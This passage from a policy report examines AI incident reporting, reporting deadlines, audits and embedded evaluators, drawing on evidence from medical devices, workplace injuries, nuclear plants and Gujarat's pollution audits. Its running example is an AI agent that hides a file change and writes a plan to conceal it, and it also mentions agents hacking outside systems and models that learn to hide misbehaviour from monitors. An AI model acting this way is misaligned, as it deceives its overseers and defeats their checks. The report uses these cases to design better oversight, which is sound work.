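An engineer or a program then triages the alerts, deciding which are false or trivial and which need attention. Every closed alert should have a recorded reason, and a reviewer should read a random sample of the closed alerts. If staff close 10,000 alerts in a month and the reviewer finds no mistakes in a sample of 300, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), but staff could still have wrongly closed almost 100 alerts. Reviewers should therefore read a much larger sample, or all, of the closed alerts that might involve deception or access to outside systems.

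### Who decides what the event was

Classification means deciding whether the event meets a legal definition, and the definitions are very open to interpretation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. In the example, the answer depends on whether hiding one file change shows a "materially" higher risk, and a product manager with a launch on Friday could honestly conclude that it doesn't.

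The person who classifies incidents should work outside the team that owns the product, and their pay should not depend on the launch. They should see the raw evidence as well as the product team's summary. It also helps if escalating an event is easier than dismissing it. For example, any employee could send an event to the classifier, but two people would have to agree to close a serious one. Senior staff would see some events that turn out to be harmless, but missing a real incident would be much worse.

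The most valuable control at this stage is a written reason for every decision not to report, because regulators usually never learn of these decisions and so can't question them. The note should give the facts known at the time, the legal category that staff considered, the element of that category they thought was missing, and the evidence that would make them reopen the case. It should be specific enough for a later reviewer to check, such as "The agent hid one change to a formatting file, and 90 days of server records show no others" rather than "No catastrophic risk."

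FDA rules already require US medical device makers to keep records of how they decided whether an event was reportable (21 CFR 803.18). An AI company's lawyers may advise against keeping similar records because they could be used against the company, which is a good reason for a law to require them of every developer.

If the person classifying an incident doesn't respond within a set time, such as four hours, the system should escalate it to a deputy and then to the head of safety. The system should also show related entries together, so that a team handling one incident can see what another team noticed weeks earlier. This could have helped OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face breach. One named officer should have the authority to file the report without asking the chief executive or the head of product. Either of them could add a written objection but not block the report, because that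 would let one person undo all the earlier controls.

### A 72-hour deadline

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the period starts either with a "determination" that an incident has occurred or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. These two events can be days apart.

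| Time | What happens | Hours since engineers had the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 18:00 | Engineers have the server record, the edited log and the agent's written plan to hide the change | 0 |
| Thursday, 18:00 | The report is due | 72 |
| Friday, 12:00 | A committee meets and determines that a critical safety incident occurred | 90 |
| Monday, 12:00 | The company files its report | 162 |

The report arrives 90 hours late. But if the company dates its belief from the committee meeting, the report seems to be exactly on time, and a regulator who sees only the form has no reason to doubt it.

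The more natural reading of "or" is that the earlier event starts the clock. A company might argue that it can choose the later one, but this would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless, since a committee will rarely determine that an incident happened before anyone has facts to support the belief. The provision also doesn't say whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The FDA's rules for device makers are clearer. For the ordinary 30-day report, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event when any of its employees does.

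A company can delay classifying an incident without intending to. If a committee meets once a week and incidents occur at random times, the average wait for a meeting is half a week, or 84 hours, which is longer than the reporting period. The committee should therefore meet whenever a possible incident comes up. Better still, the log could start the clock as soon as an engineer records facts that might support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and only whoever classifies the incident could stop it, with a written reason. If the company is still unsure when the report is due, it can file a short one and explain what it doesn't yet know.

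### Correction and follow-up

First reports are often wrong, so the company needs a rule for correcting them. New York makes corrections optional. According to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer that discovers more information after filing "may file an amended report". A company's own procedure should require an amended report for any change that would matter to the regulator, and set a deadline for filing it. The log should keep both versions and show when staff learned of the error.

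After a repair, someone other than the engineer who made it should check that it works. The EU's code of practice supports this check by requiring a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, as Kodama and Chen explain.

Without such a check, the cause of an incident can easily go uncorrected. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, studied Michigan workplaces where someone had been seriously injured. Inspectors visited 465 of them, generally within six months, and found that 246 employers had not corrected the hazard before the inspection, although the injury gave them an obvious reason to do so. Inspectors went only where the hazard seemed correctable, so the figure doesn't describe all workplaces.

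### Late reports on medical devices

Medical device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve one of their products. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,432,548 first reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compares the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

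| Time from notification to report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, puts the number of late reports at more than 1.2 million, but this seems to include the 685,094 reports without usable dates. Of the reports with usable dates, about 600,000 (16 per cent) were late. The share was higher for high-risk devices (22.4 per cent) than for low-risk ones (6.9 per cent).

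*Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) reports that three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for 54.8 per cent of the late reports. Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. The manufacturer of one glucose monitor had steadily sent reports on time, then submitted all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held reports back or had needed time to verify them.

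The study relies on the manufacturers' own dates, so a company that used the trick in the New York example, dating its knowledge from a committee meeting, would appear to have reported on time. The study also covers only events that manufacturers eventually reported, so it can't show how many they never reported.

Becton Dickinson (BD) had the most late reports. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that they came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and were not delayed customer complaints. If so, BD should have recognised the events earlier, but searching for them also made its record look worse. A competitor that had not reviewed its old records would have appeared to report more promptly.

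### Injury logs and independent records

To find events that companies never reported, researchers need a source that the companies don't control. Reilly and colleagues used hospital records from Michigan. Since 2015, employers there have had to report within 24 hours when a worker is hospitalized with an acute work injury. The state's 134 hospitals separately send records of such patients to the state. Reilly and colleagues matched the employer reports to the hospital records for 2016 to 2018 by name, company, date and type of injury.

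The researchers found 2,887 injured workers. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6 per cent, and the rate did not rise significantly over the three years. Companies with at least 250 employees were more likely to comply, which is mildly encouraging for AI, where the developers with the heaviest duties are large. Employers also reported events that the rule did not cover, such as heart attacks, car crashes and brief hospital visits, and the researchers excluded 257 of these reports.

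The true reporting rate may have been lower still. Hospitals had records of 2,238 workers, of whom employers reported only 611 (27 per cent). If a worker's chance of appearing in one set of records did not depend on appearing in the other, the total number of injured workers would be about 4,600 (1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611), and employers would have missed almost three-quarters of them. That assumption is uncertain, and any failure to match a worker's records across the two sets would make the estimate too high. Even so, neither source was close to complete, since hospitals missed 649 workers whom employers reported.

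The results of government audits of injury logs depend heavily on what auditors compare. Many US employers must log injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988) cited two studies in which about 23 per cent of the work sites visited had under-recorded injuries, and another in which about half of 40 chemical companies had incomplete logs.

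OSHA later began auditing about 250 of the roughly 130,000 work sites in high-hazard industries each year, and an analysis of those audits found that the logs were more than 90 per cent accurate. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) explained why that figure may be too high. Inspectors mostly checked the logs against other records from the employer, and they interviewed workers in only about half of the audits. Because the audits took place around two years after the injuries, many workers had left or forgotten the details.

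For the same report, GAO surveyed occupational health practitioners, more than a third of whom said that employers or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would stay off the log, which excludes injuries that need only first aid. An AI company could similarly press an engineer to describe an agent's deception as a "logging error". The incident would then be treated as trivial at every later step, even if everyone followed the procedure correctly.

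OSHA then ran a special inspection programme from 2009 to 2012, which included interviews with employees. It found record-keeping violations at close to half of the facilities inspected, according to Fagan and Hodgson's *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (2017). This doesn't directly contradict the earlier figure of 90 per cent, since a site with one mistake among 20 injuries has a violation but a log that is 95 per cent accurate. The interviews also showed that injuries were missing because workers feared reprisals and employers' disciplinary programmes.

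Injury records also tend to be less complete where employees think their company does not take safety seriously. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury counts of 38 construction companies with medical claims. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* summarises their finding that 81 per cent of eligible injuries went unreported where the safety climate (employees' shared view of how seriously the company takes safety) was poor, and 47 per cent where it was good. The log therefore still needs checking in companies with a good safety climate.

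More recent research on nurses exposed to patients' blood found a similar pattern. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, each standard deviation of improvement in safety climate was associated with a 23 per cent lower prevalence of under-reporting. Prevalence was 56 per cent higher among nurses who knew little or nothing about the reporting procedure, while biosafety training made no clear difference. These are correlations, and well-run hospitals may differ in other ways. Still, an AI company could cheaply make sure that every engineer knows where to report an incident.

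### The reward for not looking

BD's case shows that a duty to report, like a habit of publishing corrections, can make the more careful company look worse. Two developers might each have 40 events a year that they would have to report if they knew about them. A careful developer that monitors its agents closely might find 36 of them, while a careless one might find eight.

The careful developer also takes on more legal risk. Deadlines under the state laws start when a developer discovers an incident or learns certain facts. The careful developer could file late or make a mistake on any of its 36 incidents, while the careless one breaks no reporting deadline for the 32 it never noticed. The careless developer could still face legal trouble if its framework promised better monitoring, or if a victim found one of the missing incidents and traced it to the developer. But many incidents inside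 a company have no outside victim.

Fagan and Hodgson similarly concluded that injury logs with lower reported rates are more likely to under-record injuries. A regulator that rewards low counts may therefore reward the companies that keep the least complete records.

Training an AI model to stop setting off an alarm may only teach it to hide misbehaviour, as may training on its chain of thought. The incident log alone is therefore not enough to tell whether fewer alerts mean better behaviour.

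### How nuclear plants record small problems

US nuclear plants deal with part of this problem by recording far more than they have to report. Federal rules require them to identify and correct problems promptly and, if a problem is significant, to find its cause and prevent it from happening again. Each plant does this through a corrective action programme, in which any worker can file a condition report about anything from a mislabelled valve to a failed pump. A screening group ranks the reports, often daily, and gives each one an owner and a deadline.

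A plant may file thousands of these reports a year, and most lead only to a small repair, but they are more useful in bulk. If staff label each report by equipment and cause, ten minor complaints about the same type of valve can reveal a fault before one of the valves fails. With so many reports, a single one is also weak evidence about the person who filed it or the team it concerns, so people have less reason to hide one.

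Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can read the reports. The NRC normally doesn't issue a formal citation for a minor violation if the plant has entered it in the programme and is correcting it, unless the violation was wilful or repeated. This gives plants a reason to record problems.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires that the information a plant gives the NRC, and the records the rules require it to keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This covers omissions, and it applies to required records even if the plant never sends them to the NRC. The plant must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information that has a significant implication for public health and safety and that no other rule requires it to report. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report an agent's escape that they considered serious, even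 if it did not fit any listed category of incident.

The notification duty has the same weakness as the AI laws. A plant violates it only by withholding information that the plant itself has identified as significant, so on its own the duty would reward plants for not looking closely. The separate duty to identify problems promptly makes this much riskier.

An AI developer could copy the programme, but it would need software to do much of the sorting. Staff could not review Anthropic's 141,006 instances of unintended internet access in a daily meeting. Random sampling would not be enough either, since a sample of 300 would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the three website hacks. The software would have to send a person every case with a specific warning sign, such as a successful login to an outside system.

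### Making it safer to report and riskier not to look

US pilots can report near misses and other unsafe events to a system that NASA runs separately from the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports within ten days can generally avoid a fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

AI law could offer similar protection to developers that find a near miss themselves and report it promptly. Companies would also have to protect engineers who admit mistakes, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet, since fear of punishment kept injuries out of employers' logs. Both protections need limits. A developer should not be able to avoid a penalty by calling a serious incident a near miss, or by reporting it only after hearing that a journalist has the story.

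According to Schneider, one measure Everhart and colleagues suggest is for the FDA or another organisation to publish a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. This could embarrass companies into reporting on time, but it could also discourage them from searching old records the way BD did. A fairer list would separate the late reports a company found in its own review from those an inspector or victim found first.

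Regulators could also ask how much each developer monitors. Delaney and colleagues want regular reports on internal AI use to cover both the misbehaviour a company has observed and its systems for detecting it. A reader could then see, for example, that one developer found 36 incidents while monitoring all its agents and another found eight while monitoring a fifth of its own.

The most direct way to check a developer's incident count is to compare it with independent data, much as Reilly and colleagues used records from 134 hospitals. AI has no equivalent source, but the records of cloud providers, software repositories and the companies that agents break into contain some evidence, which a regulator could compare with the reports it has received. These records will reveal little about an agent that deceives its developer entirely within the developer's own network.

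For those incidents, an outside tester could plant fake ones and count how many reach the log. Suppose a tester plants 20 and staff log 14, a detection rate of 70 per cent. If the log also contains 35 real incidents, the true number is probably around 50. But with only 20 planted incidents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 77. It could be higher still if real incidents are harder to spot than fake ones, as they may well be when a capable model is trying to hide them.

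## Who checks the controls

A developer can write excellent rules for testing and incident reporting and then ignore them, so someone has to check whether staff follow the rules and whether the rules work. The checker could be an executive who signs a statement, an internal auditor, an outside auditor who comes once a year, or an outside assessor who works in the company's offices for months. The check is worth little if the checker cannot see the relevant records or could lose money or access by reporting bad news.

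### Officer certification

In an officer certification, a named executive signs a statement that a report is accurate or that controls work. Its main appeal is that it makes someone who can override the controls answerable for them. Chief executives of listed US companies have had to certify their accounts since 2002.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, went furthest in its June 2024 draft. That draft would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The certification would have described the model's hazardous capabilities and test results, and assessed the risk that the company's own safety protocol would not prevent harm. A new state office would have reviewed the certifications and published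 a summary of its findings. The draft would also have required developers to certify, within 30 days of a model's commercial launch, how they had tested it and what they found.

Perjury is a felony in California, with a maximum sentence of four years. Under the state's penal code, stating as fact something you do not know to be true is treated like stating something you know to be false, although prosecutors must still prove that the falsehood was wilful. An executive who certified an 18.0 per cent success rate in the hacking test without asking about the 60 crashed attempts would have taken a personal risk, and a prudent executive would have made the head of testing sign first.

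The threat of a criminal penalty works less well for judgements than for facts such as the number of attempts. If an executive swears that a protocol is strong enough, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the executive did not believe it. In August 2024, lawmakers replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. They then passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

A year later, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested something milder. Each developer would name the corporate officer primarily responsible for its safety framework. The developer itself would certify publicly that it complies with that framework, and the proposal attaches no personal penalty to the officer. Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance would be illegal, but companies would have 30 days to fix a violation. That grace period is fair to a company that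 miscounted a survey but too generous to one that understated a hacking score, because the company could launch the model, wait for the attorney general to notice, and then correct the score without paying a penalty.

New York's Department of Financial Services already has a scheme for a related problem: it requires yearly cybersecurity statements from banks and insurers. It has collected them since 2018 under a regulation called 23 NYCRR Part 500, which it tightened in 2023. Every April, a company's executives now sign a statement that either certifies that the company materially complied during the previous year, or admits that it did not, names the sections it breached and gives a timetable for fixing the breaches.

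The admission is useful because it gives executives an alternative to signing something they doubt. The regulation also requires companies to base the certification on records that can demonstrate compliance, and to keep those records for five years. Besides adding a signature, a similar rule for AI would require developers to keep the evidence behind their claims, which none of the state AI laws now requires.

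Even so, the department has had to find false certifications itself. While investigating data breaches at National Securities Corporation, a brokerage licensed to sell insurance, it found that the company had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In a 2021 settlement, the company, rather than the person who signed the certification, paid a $3 million penalty.

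An executive's signature shows who is responsible, but not that the executive looked at anything. The executive can demand any record in the company but usually sees only what subordinates send up. The company also pays the executive, often partly in shares that gain value when a launch goes well. An executive who finds a problem also decides whether outsiders hear about it.

### Internal audit

An internal audit unit can check the controls. Schuett argues for one at AI companies largely because of gaps in what directors know. Internal auditors can find risk practices that exist only on paper and report risks to the board without management editing the account. Employees who are afraid to complain to their manager can also go to the auditors. Schuett expected such a unit to slow some work down, and its value depends on hiring people who can recognise bad practices.

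A board that wants an audit has to decide how much it will cover. If it covers only the hacking test, auditors would recalculate the success rate and check the date on the protocol. In a broader audit, they would also investigate why the people who approved the release saw only one of the two possible figures. The narrower audit is easier to finish before a launch, but it would miss an executive who habitually keeps bad results from the board.

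Staffing is probably the harder decision. Employees know the company's systems and can handle secret material, but they audit their friends and may want a job on the product team later. An outside firm is more independent, but it needs time to learn the systems, and giving it access creates another way for the company's secrets to be stolen. Many companies in other industries combine the two, with a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists. AI companies may have to do the same, because most of the people who can judge a hacking test build such tests for a living. Professional standards bar internal auditors from assessing an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so a developer cannot simply move an engineer to the audit team to review their own recent work.

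Annual audits would be too infrequent on their own. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in 2026, and an auditor who came once a year would have examined at least two of them after the model was in use. A sensible compromise would be a short check before each release and a yearly audit of things that change slowly, such as who can edit logs.

Auditors also need to see sensitive material, and each new account with broad access is a target for hackers. But auditors rarely need a copy of the model's weights. Interviews and permission to read the logs without changing or exporting them would be enough to investigate the 60 crashes.

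The company pays for internal audit, so the auditor's independence depends on the board. Under internal auditing standards, the board approves the audit unit's budget and the appointment and removal of its head, which makes it harder for a chief executive to punish an unwelcome report. This protection is weak where the chief executive dominates the board. The state AI laws also do not require developers to show internal audit reports to anyone outside the company.

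Directors have a legal reason to want the reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of a Delaware AI company who never ask about safety tests could face a similar claim. Any damages would go to the company, however, so someone harmed by a false system card would need other legal grounds to sue.

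New York's cybersecurity rules require the largest financial companies to have independent audits of their cybersecurity programmes. A company's own employees may carry out the audits if those employees are free from influence by its owners and managers. An AI regulator could also begin by allowing internal auditors, provided that it could read the results.

### Periodic outside audits

In principle, outside auditors can tell the public what they found. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine a limited kind of audit, in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, expose secrets and sometimes damage a company's reputation. They offer companies minimalist to comprehensive options for decisions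 such as who conducts the review and what the public learns. A company with a weak framework could still pass, because the review tests only whether the company follows it.

How much such a review proves depends on what the reviewer had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice |
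| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's statements for granted and examines more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

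In the hacking test, an auditor at level 1 might recalculate the success rate from logs the company had selected. At level 2, the auditor could also ask engineers about the crashes and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. If the company had skilfully forged the logs, only an auditor at level 4 could be confident of detecting the forgery. An audit report that omits its level therefore leaves the reader unsure how much "no problems found" means.

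Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows. But they also recommend rules that would bind those organisations. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

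Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would extend this audit nationwide, would add some protection for auditors' independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. But the developer could still choose the next year's auditor, and could restrict what auditors copy or even write down. An auditor who cannot keep any notes would find it hard to defend a finding that the company later disputes.

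The bill's rules for the largest developers are stronger. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would report at least every six months on whether a company's safeguards, governance and monitoring were adequate. The verifier would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold it from the department. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on the plan. The company could redact the public version of the report, but officials could see the full one.

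Verifiers would also risk their licences by being too lenient. The department would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier in doubt would therefore have good reason to report the problem. This could lead to long lists of minor faults, but that is probably a smaller problem than too few warnings.

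The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse work that could bankrupt it after one disaster. But a careless verifier would owe the victims nothing, so its main incentive to be careful has to be the threat of losing its licence.

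California has started by regulating the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's office calls these the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

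The register need not be fully operating until 1 January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, and no model has yet been audited under the laws. Illinois's first audits are due a year before the register's deadline, so developers there may have to choose auditors before any state has finished deciding who is qualified.

### Assessors inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly the records a company has kept. An assessor who works inside the company can watch a test run and ask about crashes the same day. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that only the developer's staff use, and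 many depend on procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every agent. An outsider who can access only the finished model can't check those internal models or procedures.

Anthropic has given an outside group the broadest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto a report.

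This is an improvement on earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an older agreement and saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but if it had blocked a critical review, readers would never have known the review existed.

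METR's next review shows how much difference access can make. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed for the analysis.

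METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. METR published that finding, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for estimating how fast the company's models were improving, so METR could not publish it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This prevents a company from making a report look complete when it isn't, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

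Some critics doubt that METR is an adequate check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, as METR itself has disclosed. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also considers the team too small and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

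The November review partly answers this criticism, since friendship evidently did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic on a sensitive point. It cannot show whether METR would be as frank if a disagreement threatened a launch or METR's access.

OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme announced in November appears to give them much less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge.

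Of the four, the nonprofit Transluce gives the fullest account of the terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts of past training and test runs, and safety case documents, though Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

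Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. It also prohibits Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, even though the team will have access to at least one. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including any that Transluce cannot publish, such as evidence that an internal model was deceiving its developers.

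Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine oversight of themselves or their successors. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A company that has been reasonable about access has very little to lose by granting this right, so a refusal would be a bad sign.

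Legal responsibility is the weakest part of these arrangements. The state bans on false statements apply to developers, so an assessor that published a careless report would mainly risk its reputation. The bans are not limited to public statements, so they might apply to a developer that lied to its assessors about catastrophic risk, though nobody has tested this in court.

### The Gujarat experiment

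Auditors who depend on the companies they check are an old problem, and economists have tested a remedy in a large experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what would happen if plants could no longer choose or pay their own auditors.

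Over two years they studied 473 plants, of which they randomly assigned 233 to a new system. The others continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
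- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. On those figures, auditors reported only about one violation in eight. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit, much as the 18.0 per cent result in the hacking test is just below the 20 per cent threshold.

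Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the researchers had simply found more honest people.

The better audits also led plants under the new system to cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This is a modest change, enough to move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution levels follow a bell curve. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, as one would expect if plants feared the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less without those penalties.

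The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the fixed fee, for instance, might not get the same result. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Which AI arrangements share those features

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who repeats the checks | Reward for accuracy |
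|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | None |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central fund | Independent technicians | Higher pay in the second year |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | Anyone the Commerce Department requires | Keeping the licence |
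| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | No fee; Anthropic supplies free model use | Nobody | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with Transluce | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Nobody | None |

The Illinois audit most resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. Illinois auditors must follow professional standards and sign their reports, which may help, but auditors in Gujarat misreported even though they needed the regulator's approval.

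METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they assess, which removes the most obvious reason to please them, but they still depend on developers for access. An assessor that embarrasses an AI company could lose next year's invitation, much as an auditor in Gujarat who reported honestly could lose next year's contract. Losing access may matter as much as losing money to a nonprofit whose influence comes from knowing what happens inside the leading companies.

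Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. This power is similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but the department would have to use it at random. If it ordered repeats only after an incident, a lenient verifier could expect to go years without a repeat. For many tests, repeating the calculations would also take little time. In the hacking example, a second assessor could recalculate the success rate from the stored logs in a day or two, without running the model again.

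California's AB 1 is the only one of these proposals that would take the choice of checker away from the developer, because the state would assign the evaluators. Voluntary agreements are least able to copy this part of the Gujarat reform. Mowshowitz sums up the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". Combining evaluators with enforcement matters because Gujarat's worst polluters risked penalties. A state-assigned evaluator would still depend on the developer if the developer set the fee or could end the contract, so the bill's rules on pay and removal deserve as much attention as its rules on assignment.

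A shortage of assessors may limit any of these reforms. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and only a handful of other groups have comparable experience. If a state drew names at random from a list of five, each developer would soon know all of them, and an assessor hoping for a job in the industry would have so few possible employers that they would be reluctant to offend any of them. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are. Regulators could also train their own evaluators, but would have to compete with the developers' salaries.

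## Evidence from financial reporting

Accounting offers the most direct evidence on whether requiring internal controls makes reports more reliable, because US law has imposed versions of that requirement since 1977. Studies suggest that the later, fuller versions made company accounts somewhat more reliable. They also show that a company's official report on its controls usually does not warn investors before a serious error emerges.

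### Three US mandates

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after hundreds of companies admitted to bribes and other questionable payments, many of them hidden in the books. The act banned the bribery of foreign officials and created a duty to maintain internal accounting controls, a duty the SEC later tried to apply to SolarWinds' computer security. The act does not require anyone to report on those controls or audit them.

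The second mandate, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA), followed the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than a thousand banks failed. It covers controls over financial reporting at larger banks. The third, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applied similar rules to listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

| Provision | Who must comply | What they must do |
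|---|---|---|
| Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (1977) | Companies that report to the SEC | Keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls |
| FDICIA (1991) | Banks with assets of at least $500 million, later $1 billion | Management reports yearly on the controls; an outside accountant attests to that report |
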